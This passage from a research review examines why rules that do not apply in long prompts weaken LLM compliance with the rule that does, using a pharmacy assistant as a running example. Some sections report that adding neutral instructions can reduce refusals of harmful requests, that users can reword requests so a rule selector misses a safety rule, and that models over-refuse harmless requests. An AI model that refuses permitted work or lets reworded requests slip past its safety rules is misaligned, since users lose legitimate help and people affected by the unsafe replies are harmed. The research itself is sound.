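Models that grade other models' answers can also read a whole list of criteria at once or take them one at a time. *RubricEval* (2026) found that taking them one at a time was more reliable, and suggests reduced interference as a likely reason. But each criterion then needs its own call to the model, so a second-level SafePyramid policy would need about 29 calls for each conversation.

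*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often the two methods agree. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict under both methods on 89 percent of criteria, but the methods agreed on every criterion in only 36 percent of conversations. Repeating an identical evaluation gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time, so random variation explains little of the disagreement.

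Every criterion in that test requires a real judgement, so the result is mostly about load. The test also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a verdict that changes when other criteria are present may have improved, as GPT-5.5's first-level scores suggest can happen.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded 5,003 pairs of answers and criteria both ways with newer models. The choice of method changed the numbers but none of their main conclusions. But those conclusions compare language models with cheaper classifiers, so they could hold even if the two methods differed moderately in accuracy.

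### Several policies at once

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests guard models with several complete policies in the prompt. It counts an answer as correct only if the model classifies the text correctly under every policy.

| Original model | Correct under all policies | After further training as gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
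| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |

OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent, and the general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2 percent. These low scores may largely reflect the number of policies, which OpenAI does not give. If errors are independent, a score of 46.3 percent corresponds to 86 percent accuracy on each policy with five policies, and 93 percent with ten. The table has no scores for the same texts with one policy at a time, so it cannot show whether a second policy makes the first harder to apply. It does show that training for this kind of task helps, since the two gpt-oss-safeguard models score 11 to 14 points higher than the gpt-oss models they were trained from.

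The guide's remark that extra policies reduce accuracy somewhat is more direct evidence, but OpenAI gives no figures. The guide suggests experimenting with adding and removing policies, and compressing each one to 300 to 600 tokens, including definitions and one or two examples of each kind. It also recommends stating which policy takes precedence in a conflict and leaving the model plenty of room to reason. A company could instead retrieve only the clauses that seem relevant, as *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) did with the rules of Reddit communities.

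OpenAI's advice on length comes from early testing on its own model, and a guard model trained on longer policies may handle them better. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on policies of 1 to 100 rules, lengthening some policies with relevant rules that the conversation did not break. Their largest model listed exactly the right rules in 77.2 percent of test cases with 51 to 100 rules, compared with 77.1 percent across policies of all lengths.

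The longer policies came with different conversations, so this is not a controlled test of length. The scores are also not comparable with SafePyramid's. Half of the test cases contain no violation, so a guard that always answered "none" would score 50 percent on exact match.

On the same cases, GPT-5.2 matched exactly only 52.7 percent of the time, and more than half of the rules it reported as broken had not been broken. Training with unbroken rules on the same subject may prevent such false alarms, but Feng and colleagues did not train a version without those rules for comparison. The trained guard also did worse than GPT-5.2 on DynaBench, a separate test of user-written rules, matching exactly in 70.7 percent of cases compared with 82.9 percent for GPT-5.2.

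## Possible causes of the interference

An inapplicable rule could reduce compliance with the target rule in at least five ways. The model may have too much text to attend to, or it may confuse the target with similar rules. The added rules may push the target to a worse place in the prompt. The model may misidentify which conditions hold, or a long list of rules may change how it behaves in general. The cause matters in practice because the pharmacy can move a rule without any drawback, while removing the other rules could leave some customers without advice they need.

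### More text to attend to

A language model produces each word by drawing on the text before it. Its attention mechanism gives each earlier piece of text a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In simplified form, the weight on the target rule is

w = e^s(target) / (e^s(target) + sum of e^s for everything else)

Any extra text adds terms to the denominator of the attention softmax, so the target rule's weight falls even if the text is harmless. If this causes the interference, filler should hurt as much as rules of the same length do.

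Length alone can reduce accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the information and the question in short problems. At that length, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 percent. When blank space replaced the irrelevant text, the accuracy of two small open models still fell by at least 7 points on every task.

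However, another of their experiments counts against the attention explanation. Du and colleagues blocked these two models from attending to the filler, so it could not take any attention weight. At 30,000 tokens the models still lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task. The greater distance between the information and the question is unlikely to be the full explanation, because accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when the blank space came first and the information stood right next to the question.

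Length probably explains little of the harm from thirty short rules, which come to perhaps 1,000 tokens, far less than most of these tests used. The stronger models were also less affected by length. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task with up to 30,000 blank tokens. (A Claude model apparently lost 68 points on general knowledge, but its published results for two different tasks are identical, so the table probably contains an error.) In the tax experiment by Zhou and colleagues, placeholder text did much less harm than irrelevant forms. Length could matter more in a system prompt of several thousand words.

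A very short text can also do harm. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" and found that the model's score for "Berlin" dropped by 1.1, which cuts its odds to about a third relative to any word whose score stays the same. They traced part of the effect to about 1 percent of the model's attention heads, the components that weigh each part of the text. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the added sentence. Blocking about ten such heads from reading the added text recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on four other tasks.

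The five models in that study were small and had no training as assistants. But the result suggests that the content of the added text can matter more than its length. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score for "Berlin" by 1.8, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. A related rule might help in the same way.

### Competition between similar rules

A rule about children's doses has more in common with an overdose message than a rule about parcels does, so it probably gets a higher attention score and takes more weight from the target. If so, on-topic rules should interfere more than off-topic rules of the same length.

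The best evidence for this comes from tests with documents. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed one passage containing the answer to a question among many others. They held the total length constant, at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of passages that were on the same topic but did not contain the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or one filler sentence repeated. Accuracy fell as the share of related passages rose, most steeply at the start. In one case, the first tenth of the related passages caused 58 percent of the total drop in accuracy.

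Gao and colleagues also measured attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B, using the heads that find relevant passages. Related passages scored about 2 to 3 below the passage with the answer, and the repeated filler scored about 7 to 10 below it. Attention weights grow exponentially with these scores, so the average gap of 5.83 between related passages and filler gives each related token about 340 times the weight of a filler token.

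Suppose the pharmacy's rules are all the same length and behave like these passages. If the i-th added rule scores dᵢ below the target, the formula becomes

w = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(−dᵢ))

The target rule keeps 99 percent of the weight when thirty off-topic rules each score 8 below it, but only 29 percent when thirty on-topic rules each score 2.5 below it. The first two on-topic rules each reduce its share by about 7 percentage points, and the other 28 reduce it by about 2 points each on average.

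This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because the filler was a sentence about grass and sky, whereas a rule about parcels is still a rule. Higher attention weight also does not necessarily mean better compliance. When Gao and colleagues adjusted the model to concentrate its attention on the highest-scoring text, accuracy fell, which they attribute to the model never having trained with that setting.

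Older evidence also suggests this. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) found that irrelevant sentences were generally more distracting when they were on the same topic as the problem. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) found that one small model did worse as distractors became denser in a prompt of fixed length.

Shared wording may matter more than shared subject, though. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues had models find one record among 300, again at a fixed length.

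| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject, different attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different person or thing | 89% | 97% |
| Similar name | 100% | 98% |

Only Claude's 11-point drop was statistically significant, and the percentages suggest it was four errors in 36 queries. The records in the same format probably also shared the subject, so the study does not isolate the effect of wording. But if wording matters, off-topic rules will also do some harm, because "If a parcel arrives damaged, offer a replacement", for example, has the same form as the target rule.

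In psychology, proactive interference occurs when older memories disrupt the recall of newer, similar ones. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for it with a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock". The models had to give the latest entry in each of 46 categories. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of entries per category, and most wrong answers were older entries from the right category. Telling the models to forget the older entries made little difference.

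This task is harder than choosing between rules in one respect. Only the order of the entries makes "Pollock" right and "Braque" wrong, whereas the pharmacy's rules have different conditions. Much of the difficulty also came from the number of categories the models had to report. In another test, that number varied while the stream always had at least 125 entries in each of the 46 categories. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but got less than 5 percent right when it had to report all 46, although the stream was equally long. Wang and Sun conclude that interference is distinct from length. But the result also shows that over a hundred outdated entries per category had little effect on this model's accuracy when it had to give only two answers, which is closer to the pharmacy's situation.

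The order of the rules may matter too. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in all of them, earlier items disrupted the recall of later ones more than the reverse. If rules behave the same way, on-topic rules will do more harm before the target than after it. When McMillan varied the length of the instruction file, he kept the target on the second line, so nearly all the added text came after it, which may have been the less harmful order.

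### A worse position in the prompt

Adding rules above the target rule moves it further down the prompt, and adding rules below it puts more text between it and the user's message. Models often make better use of material at the beginning or end of a long input than of material in the middle. If position alone explains the harm, the harm should disappear when the target rule stays in the same position.

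Position affects compliance, but the direction of the effect varies between models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed requirements near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. Kutomanov describes a similar split in an earlier study, where GPT-4 favoured early items and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Averaging over several models could therefore hide a position effect that is large in each of them.

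McMillan detected no position effect in coding agents, but this is weaker evidence than the result for file length, because the Bayesian analysis did not favour the absence of an effect.

Repeating a rule does not reliably make up for a bad position. In the placement experiment from *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, compliance was 34 percent when the rule appeared in both the closing paragraph and the table, 8 points lower than when it appeared in the table alone. However, Kutomanov cites a study of long conversations in which repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points. The repetition may have helped because it came immediately before the answer.

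Lengthening a prompt changes the target rule's distance from the start of the prompt, from the user's message, or both. Prompts of equal length can keep both distances the same, so position cannot explain differences between the three longer versions in the four-condition test if the target rule is in the same place in each.

### Testing each condition

A model can attend to the right rules and still misjudge which of them applies. Each added rule gives it another condition to check and another chance to make an error. If such errors cause the interference, reasoning before the answer should reduce it, and vague conditions should make it worse.

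The most detailed account of how a model handles a condition comes from an experiment by Thavarasa and Sukumar, who used a rule that gives "dog" for numbers above 5 and "cat" otherwise. The table gives the usual outcome in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, and shows how sharp the boundary is between the layers that represent the condition and those that choose the word. In each row, the model saw this rule and a number above 5, so it would normally have answered "dog", but the researchers replaced its state at the end of the prompt with the state from another run. The swapped rule gives "cat" for numbers above 5 and "dog" otherwise.

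| Run that supplied the state | Condition in that run | Answer in that run | After copying at layer 22 | After copying at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, small number | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, large number | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, small number | False | dog | cat | dog |

In the last row, both runs would have ended in "dog", but copying the state at layer 22 produced "cat". The copied state evidently indicated that the condition was false, and the normal rule then turned "false" into "cat". The state copied one layer later carried the answer itself.

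Other interventions showed that the model first tested the condition at the number's position in the prompt, around layers 14 and 15, and that the result reached the end of the prompt by about layer 20. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to whether the condition held. Changing the state along that direction alone moved the answer 67 percent of the way, compared with 3 percent for a random direction.

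The pattern held across models and languages. In Gemma 3 4B, it also appeared with rules based on other number thresholds, set membership, or vowels, and with a rule that had three outcomes. Replacing "dog" and "cat" with "block" and "allow" made no difference, so the mechanism is not specific to animal names.

Thavarasa and Sukumar found no equally general mechanism for turning the result of the test into an action. They trained an intervention that reliably switched the answer between "dog" and "cat". In Gemma 3 4B it worked almost as well when the prompt was in Tamil or Chinese, but it hardly ever switched the answer between "fox" and "owl". The models seem to have a general representation of a condition being met, but the link from it to the required behaviour depends on the particular words.

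These results show how a model succeeds with one clear rule, but they are only weak evidence of how it fails with many. Thavarasa and Sukumar analysed only cases that the model answered correctly in all four runs, and the model could have learned the pattern from the worked examples as much as from the rule. With thirty rules, a model would have to match each rule's result to the right action. Mixing them up could cause interference, but nobody has looked for this inside a model.

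Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps models follow instructions. In *LogicIF* (2025), a test of logically complex instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved some cases only when it could think first, either because it found the answer while thinking or because it wrote out a plan. But *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes many cases in which reasoning made models break simple constraints, and *Position, Role or Label?* cites a drop in instruction-following across 15 models when they reasoned step by step. The constraints in such tests mostly apply to every answer, so models gain little from checking whether each one applies. Judging one rule at a time helped some guard models considerably, but it also removes the competing rules.

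A clear benefit from reasoning would not show that checking the rules' conditions helps, because a model that reasons often repeats the relevant rule just before it answers, which also shortens the distance to the rule and improves its position. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B recite the relevant information from a 26,000-token arithmetic problem and then solve the problem from the recited text alone. Accuracy rose from 36 to 67 percent, even though the problem had no conditions to check. A better experiment would compare a model that only copies out the rules with one that also decides whether each condition holds.

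The model's reasoning may reveal more about the cause of interference than its score does. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, sorts failures into three types: the model overlooks an instruction, notices the instructions but selects the wrong ones to follow, or selects correctly but does something else. If interference occurs because the model fails to check a rule's condition or misjudges it, adding inapplicable rules should mainly increase failures of selection. Competition for attention would be more likely to increase the number of overlooked rules.

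### A change in general behaviour

A prompt full of warnings might make a model more cautious about everything. If so, its replies should change even when no rule applies. For example, a customer who asks whether the pharmacy sells sunscreen might get an unnecessary safety notice with the answer, although the prompt has no rule about sunscreen.

Irrelevant text can shift a model's judgement in this way. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added morally irrelevant text to descriptions of everyday situations. Negative text made models more likely to call an action wrong, while positive text had a weaker and less consistent effect. The added text did not contain rules, so this is only an analogy. Irrelevant text can also make models less cautious. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) found that adding neutral instructions can make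 models refuse harmful requests less often.

A general shift in the assistant's behavior could easily be mistaken for interference, or hide it. If thirty medicine rules make the assistant more careful, it may mention poison control more often with or without the target rule. If they make it more inclined to ask questions first, it may not give the number until the second paragraph. Running the same overdose messages with the thirty rules but without the target rule would help distinguish these effects from a failure to follow the target rule.

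### What each explanation predicts for the pharmacy

The table shows the change in compliance expected under each of the five explanations in the four-condition test. Each column compares a version of the prompt with the preceding one, starting from the target rule alone.

| Explanation | Adding filler | Off-topic rules in place of filler | On-topic rules in place of off-topic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
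| More text to attend to | Falls | No change | No change |
| Competition between similar rules | Little change | Falls slightly if shared wording matters | Falls most |
| Worse position | Falls or rises, depending on the model | No change if the target stays in place | No change if the target stays in place |
| Testing each condition | No change | Falls | Falls further if the conditions are harder to rule out |
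| Change in general behaviour | Little change | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |

The invented results in the opening example were falls of 1, 2 and 5 points. That pattern would suggest that length and position matter little, but it would fit both competition and condition testing, because the on-topic rules are both more similar to the rule that applies and harder to rule out. After a message about tablets, for example, it takes more care to rule out "if the user asks about a dose for a child" than "if a parcel arrives damaged".

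A fifth version of the prompt could separate these two explanations. The pharmacy could keep the required behaviours of its on-topic rules but give them all an obviously false condition, such as "if the user writes in French". The rules would still be about medicine, so most of the 5-point fall should remain if competition causes it. If the model instead has difficulty checking whether conditions are met, most of the fall should disappear.

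Researchers have tested only parts of this table with actual rules. No experiment described so far compares on-topic with off-topic rules, varies how vague the inapplicable conditions are, or measures the harm from inapplicable rules both with and without reasoning. The prediction about general behaviour would be the easiest to check, because testing it requires only messages to which none of the rules applies.

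## Showing the model only the rules that apply

If inapplicable rules interfere with the one that applies, the obvious remedy is to leave them out. The pharmacy could keep its forty rules in a database and give the assistant only the poison-control rule when someone reports an overdose. This should remove most of the interference, whatever its cause. But it requires a step that selects the applicable rules, and if that step misses the target rule, the assistant won't receive it.

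### Selecting rules before the answer

*Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes a prompting method of the same name for customer-service assistants whose rules take the form "When X, then Y". One call to the model scores every rule from 1 to 10 for how strongly it applies to the conversation so far. Only rules that score 6 or more go into the prompt for the call that writes the reply.

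To reach a score, the model fills in a form with fixed questions. For each rule, it copies out the condition, explains whether the condition holds, and works out whether the assistant has already done what the rule requires. The last step matters because some rules stop applying once the assistant has followed them. Karov and colleagues give two rules that share the condition "the customer is ordering a pizza". The assistant should offer a two-for-one special only once, but it should not recommend pineapple at any point in the order.

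GPT-4o selected exactly the right set of rules in 84.2 percent of runs with the fixed questions, 80.9 percent with free-form reasoning, and 70.4 percent with no reasoning. Each method had only about 110 runs, so the fixed questions' lead over free-form reasoning is about four runs and could be chance. Across all 87 test conversations, most of which also tested the reply, the success rates were 90.2, 86.1 and 81.5 percent, in the same order. The fixed questions used an average of 289 output tokens per selection, free-form reasoning 405, and no reasoning 48. No version of the test put all the rules in the reply prompt, so it did not measure whether selecting rules works better than including them all.

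Adaptive Safe Context Learning lets the model decide whether to look up any rules. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave three small Qwen3 models a search tool for a document with 107 safety clauses in 21 categories. The model reasons about the request and calls the tool if it sees a possible risk. Two other versions put safety material in every prompt, either the titles of all 21 categories or the clauses found by an automatic search. With those prompts, the models tended to match harmless requests to categories or clauses that did not apply, and refused the requests. Automatic retrieval can therefore also lead a model to over-apply rules.

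Letting the model choose gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness, but without training it still refused far too often. The table shows averages over several benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
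| Looks up clauses, untrained | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Looks up clauses, trained | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Training began with examples of good lookups, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded replies that were both safe and helpful. During reinforcement learning, the models drifted toward looking up rules for everything. Wang and colleagues countered this by giving more weight to whichever choice, looking up or not, was rarer among a model's attempts at the same request. The trained model's scores probably overstate its performance somewhat, because Qwen3-Guard supplied both the rewards and the final grades, and some training requests came from the same collection as one of the refusal tests. Excluding that test, refusals still fell from about 10 to 4 percent.

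Claude Code can select rules without relying on a model's judgement. A developer ties a rule to a file pattern, such as every file in the billing folder, and the software adds the rule to the agent's input when the agent opens a matching file. Developers can also write "skills", guides that the agent sees only as a short description until it decides to open them. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that writes such rules and skills and tests whether they help. The agent opened skills in 28 of 66 attempts when they were listed only for matching files, and in none of 198 when they were listed all the time. If the developer chose the right files, a rule tied to them avoids this problem because the agent does not have to decide to open it.

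Giampieri tested the tool with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a small project with four conventions that the model often broke. The tool's rules and skills raised the pass rate on new tasks by 55 points over having none, but most of that gain may come from having the rules at all. A more relevant baseline is the project's contribution guide, which states all four conventions, placed in the file that the agent always sees. Text loaded only for matching files scored 11 points higher than this baseline, with a confidence interval from 0 to 22.5, in the one run that compared them. The two texts were also worded differently, so even those 11 points may not come from selection. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the same run's rules and skills beat having none by only 5.6 points, which could be chance.

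The pharmacy's assistant opens customers' records rather than source files. The allergy rule could enter the prompt with the record, so that the rule takes up no space until the assistant can check whether it applies. Karov and colleagues' system works similarly, since the result of a tool call can activate further rules.

### When selection pays

Whether selection improves compliance depends on four quantities, all measured on requests to which the target rule applies. Recall, R, is how often the selector includes the target rule. Compliance is s when the selector includes the rule, d when it misses the rule, and f when the prompt contains all the rules. Selection wins if

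R × s + (1 − R) × d > f

which is the same as

R > (f − d) / (s − d)

Suppose s is 0.97, d is 0.40 and f is 0.90 (invented figures). Recall must then exceed 0.50/0.57, or about 88 percent. Karov and colleagues' selector chose exactly the right rules in 84.2 percent of runs. Those runs all included the target rule, so the selector's recall was at least 84.2 percent, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it was above 88.

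Rearranging the inequality makes it easier to interpret:

1 − R < (s − f) / (s − d)

The left side is the share of cases in which the selector misses the rule. On the right, s − f is the compliance lost to the other rules, and s − d is the total compliance the rule adds. So selection helps only if the selector's miss rate is smaller than the share of the rule's effect lost to the other rules. In RuleBench, thirty extra rules removed about 7 percent of the needed rule's effect for GPT-4o and 41 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A selector for GPT-4o would have had to find the rule more than 93 percent of the time, while one for GPT-3.5 Turbo could have missed it in two cases out of five. A real selector would have to miss the rule less often than these estimates suggest, because it usually passes on several rules, not just the needed one. As models get better at ignoring irrelevant rules, selectors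 have to become more accurate to be worth using.

The threshold is also higher for rules that a model would not follow without being told to. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke an organisation's rules in 40.7 percent of risky cases when the prompt included the rules and in 95.3 percent when it did not, so compliance without the rules was below 5 percent. If d is 0.05 and the other invented figures stay the same, recall must exceed 0.92.

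Selection can also fail when the main difficulty is interpreting the relevant text rather than finding it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested whether models could tell that a contract broke an organisation's policy. Models shown only the most relevant paragraphs of the contract did not do materially better than models shown the whole contract. They struggled to decide whether legal wording met a condition, which they had to do either way. The test selected parts of the contract, not rules, but the same could happen with rules whose conditions are vague. Then s would be barely higher than f, and even a very good selector would make almost no difference.

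### Missed safety rules

The inequality treats every failure alike and assumes that the missed cases are typical. Neither is likely for a safety rule.

A selector will tend to miss the messages in which the danger is hardest to see. For example, "I took six of these, is that okay?" doesn't mention an overdose, so a selector may leave out the poison-control rule. In such cases the assistant is also less likely than usual to suggest poison control without the rule. The value of d should therefore be compliance among the missed cases, which may be much lower than average compliance without the rule. If it is 0.10 instead of 0.40, recall must exceed 0.92 instead of 0.88.

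A failure may also be worse when the rule is missing. Suppose that an assistant with the rule in its prompt fails by giving the number in the second paragraph, while an assistant without it fails by leaving the number out. If leaving it out is c times as harmful as giving it late, selection does less harm overall when

R × (1 − s) + (1 − R) × (1 − d) × c < 1 − f

With the original figures and c = 3, a selector needs recall above 96 percent to do less harm than loading every rule. A selector with 92 percent recall would raise average compliance but still do more harm.

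People who want a forbidden answer can reword a request until the selector misses the rule against it. The pharmacy could protect itself by always loading the few rules whose absence would be dangerous and selecting only among the rest. It could also lower the cut-off score from 6 to, say, 3, which would let in more inapplicable rules but miss fewer applicable ones.

### Deleting rules for good

Pruning makes the selection once, for all future requests. Liu and colleagues, whose writing tasks used up to 3,200 instructions, also built a mathematical model of which instructions to keep in a file that an agent always loads. They define the value of a file S per session as

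value(S) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ(S) − κ C(S)

Here wᵢ is the average value instruction i would have per session if the agent always followed it when relevant. qᵢ(S) is the chance that the agent follows it when relevant, C(S) is the length of the file in tokens, and κ is the cost per token. The central assumption is that adding instructions never raises compliance with those already in the file.

The model yields a limit on the size of a useful file. Suppose the sum of the qᵢ(S) can never exceed some capacity Q, however long the file is, and no instruction is worth more than w. The file's benefits are then at most w × Q. A file is worth loading only if its cost is no greater than its benefits, so

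C(S) ≤ w × Q / κ

The limit on file length does not depend on the number of candidate instructions. In the paper's example, the best instruction is useful enough to justify loading 10,000 tokens, and the agent follows at most three instructions on average, so no file longer than 30,000 tokens is worth loading.

The usefulness of this limit depends on Q, which varies widely with the type of instruction. In Arize's keyword test, GPT-5.5 followed about 4,950 instructions at once. With that Q, the limit in the example is 49.5 million tokens, far longer than any real instruction file. The limit is informative only for harder instructions, and measuring Q for those would take a separate experiment.

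Liu and colleagues also examined the practice of adding every instruction whose benefit, considered alone, exceeds its cost. In a version of the model where all instructions draw on the same limited attention, the loss from this practice grows without bound as the number of candidate instructions increases. But token costs can account for much of such a loss. In the paper's experiment, loading all 3,200 instructions instead of the best 40 lowered the value Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved by about 320 points, and only about 9 of those points came from following fewer instructions.

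Liu and colleagues prove that deleting the rules a model ignores most often can remove the most valuable ones. Compliance records show how often each rule was relevant and how often the agent followed it, but these frequencies would be the same if the rules' values were different. A policy based only on these records therefore makes the same deletions however valuable the ignored rules are.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant follows the poison-control rule in 30 percent of the cases where it applies, and each time it does is worth 100 points. It follows a rule about thanking the customer 95 percent of the time, for 0.1 points each. If both rules apply equally often, the poison-control rule provides about 300 times as much value. Deleting the rule the assistant ignores most would remove the poison-control rule, when the pharmacy should be trying to get the assistant to follow it more often.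 The pharmacy would then discover the loss only if someone reading the records noticed an overdose reply without the poison-control number and traced it to the missing rule.

Another approach is to remove a rule and measure the effect. Giampieri's tool runs the agent several times on the same tasks with and without each rule or skill, and deletes only those whose removal does no measurable harm. It also keeps anything that never entered the agent's input during the tests. For example, it would keep a poison-control rule that never entered the input because no test message involved an overdose.

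The method needs many runs because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In Giampieri's tests, the tool gave the expected verdict on six of eight items, but on only two of the four planted with a known right answer. It kept one useless skill that the agent never opened, because the agent happened to pass two tasks less often without it.

### Rules that help other rules

Adding a rule can sometimes raise compliance with another, although assuming that it never does simplifies the mathematics. In one of Liu and colleagues' 40-item files, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed an average of 12.9 applicable instructions per reply, while its compliance with the same instructions one at a time predicts only 11.0. The single-instruction rates are rough, so the prediction could be off. Still, the model may have been more likely to treat an odd instruction to use a rare word as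 a serious request when the prompt contained several such instructions.

Adding instructions can help a model follow the ones it already has. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated sample replies to find requirements that interfered with each other, then had a model write an extra instruction to reconcile them. For a text that must be comprehensive but under 200 words, the extra instruction might be to use bullet points for key details. The added instructions reduced violations by 39 percent compared with the original prompts. This contradicts the general assumption that extra instructions do harm, but it doesn't show that inapplicable rules help, because the added instructions all applied to the request. The closest evidence that inapplicable rules help is that GPT-5.5 performed better on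 simple safety policies when it read the whole policy than when it judged one rule at a time.

Compliance with two rules can rise and fall together without either rule helping the other. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found a correlation of 0.87 between DeepSeek-R1's compliance with "clear purpose" and "use unambiguous language", but a well-written reply would satisfy both even if the rules had no effect on each other. Vasileva found that models satisfied whole prompts more often than their average success rates predicted. This excess was largest, at 26 points, when the prompt contained only one rule, so interaction between rules could not have caused it there. She concluded that the effect was an artefact of differing base rates.

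The limit on file size still holds in these exceptions, because it requires only that the agent's capacity be finite. But without the assumption, the best file is no longer guaranteed to contain only rules that are worth including on their own. Liu and colleagues construct an example with three rules, two valuable and one that loses value by itself. The agent follows each valuable rule 90 percent of the time if the third rule is present, and 10 percent of the time if the file contains only the two valuable rules. The best file contains all three, but someone who tested the rules one at a time would discard the third.

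The pharmacy might have the rule "If the user has taken no more than the labelled dose, answer without a warning." This rule does not apply to an overdose, but it makes clear when the poison-control rule starts to apply. Before deleting a rule like this, the pharmacy should also check whether the model still follows the neighbouring rules without it.

### Repeating a rule before the answer

A selector can also be used without removing anything from the prompt. The pharmacy could keep all forty rules and repeat the ones that seem to apply just before the assistant answers. If compliance with a repeated rule is t, overall compliance becomes

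R × t + (1 − R) × f

This is higher than f whenever t is higher than f, even if the selector has poor recall, because a missed rule is still in the prompt. With recall of 0.80 and t = 0.95, compliance rises from 90 to 94 percent. Removing the unselected rules instead would lower compliance to about 86 percent at the same recall, even with s = 0.97. The calculation assumes that repeating a wrong rule does no harm, which is doubtful if that rule is easily confused with the one that applies.

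The evidence that reminders raise compliance is weaker than it looks. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters. Compliance fell from 86–89 percent to 67–72 percent when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. In another version, compliance was 93–100 percent when a heading marked the rule as important and a closing line told the model to remember all its formatting instructions. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do, which may explain some of the improvement.

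Mittal's tests with one to five formatting rules compare otherwise matching prompts with and without the closing line. The line raised the share of replies that followed every rule by an average of only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Its effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but with ten prompts per condition, swings that large could easily be chance. All the rules in these tests applied, and the closing line did not name any of them. A reminder that repeats one applicable rule from a long list might work better, but these tests did not measure that.

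### Enforcing rules with code

A program that checks one rule gives the same result no matter how many other rules there are. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns a coding project's instruction file into such checks. If the file forbids a command, the system blocks that command and tells the agent which rule it broke. Other checks inspect the code for forbidden patterns or connections between parts of the program that should stay separate. The agent then gets up to five rounds to correct its work.

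Sharma ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks. With the checks, 88.3 percent of the final changes contained no violations, compared with 67.0 percent when the agent had only the instruction file and 50.3 percent when another model criticised its work. The same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its final changes, so it had in effect seen the test in advance. The share of bugs fixed, a more independent measure, rose from 53.0 to 57.3 percent. The average time per task rose from 328 to 422 seconds.

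The checks also make mistakes. People who reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks had found in existing code agreed with only 83 percent of them. Some errors occur because the system is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. For example, the rule "Use pnpm", which names a tool for installing software, blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Here a program over-applies the rule, and the agent cannot use its judgement to avoid the error.

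Code also enforces only the rules written into it. *NOMOS* (2026) automatically converts written policies into checks on an agent's actions, but it extracted candidate rules from only six of eight sections of an airline's policy and eight of twelve sections of a retailer's. A missing clause is like a rule that a selector misses, except that a person can compare the policy with the checks once, before any customer is affected. A program can enforce the rules it does cover very reliably. In Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents tried five times to send forbidden requests to a service behind a filter, and the filter blocked every attempt.

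The pharmacy could easily write a program that checks whether a reply starts with the poison-control number, but deciding when a reply should start with it is harder. Once a model has found both figures, a program can compare twelve tablets with a limit of eight. Recognising that "I had a couple extra" may describe an overdose still takes a model, and if that model misses it, the program will not run the check.

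## What follows for long constitutions

Constitutions are getting longer. The one Anthropic published in January 2026 keeps almost all of its predecessor and is more than twice as long, according to the LessWrong post that shared it. OpenAI expects its Model Spec to keep expanding as models gain new abilities, as it wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If rules that do not apply weaken the one that does, this growth might weaken every rule in the document. The argument for that has three premises:

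1. In a prompt, rules that do not apply lower compliance with the rule that does.
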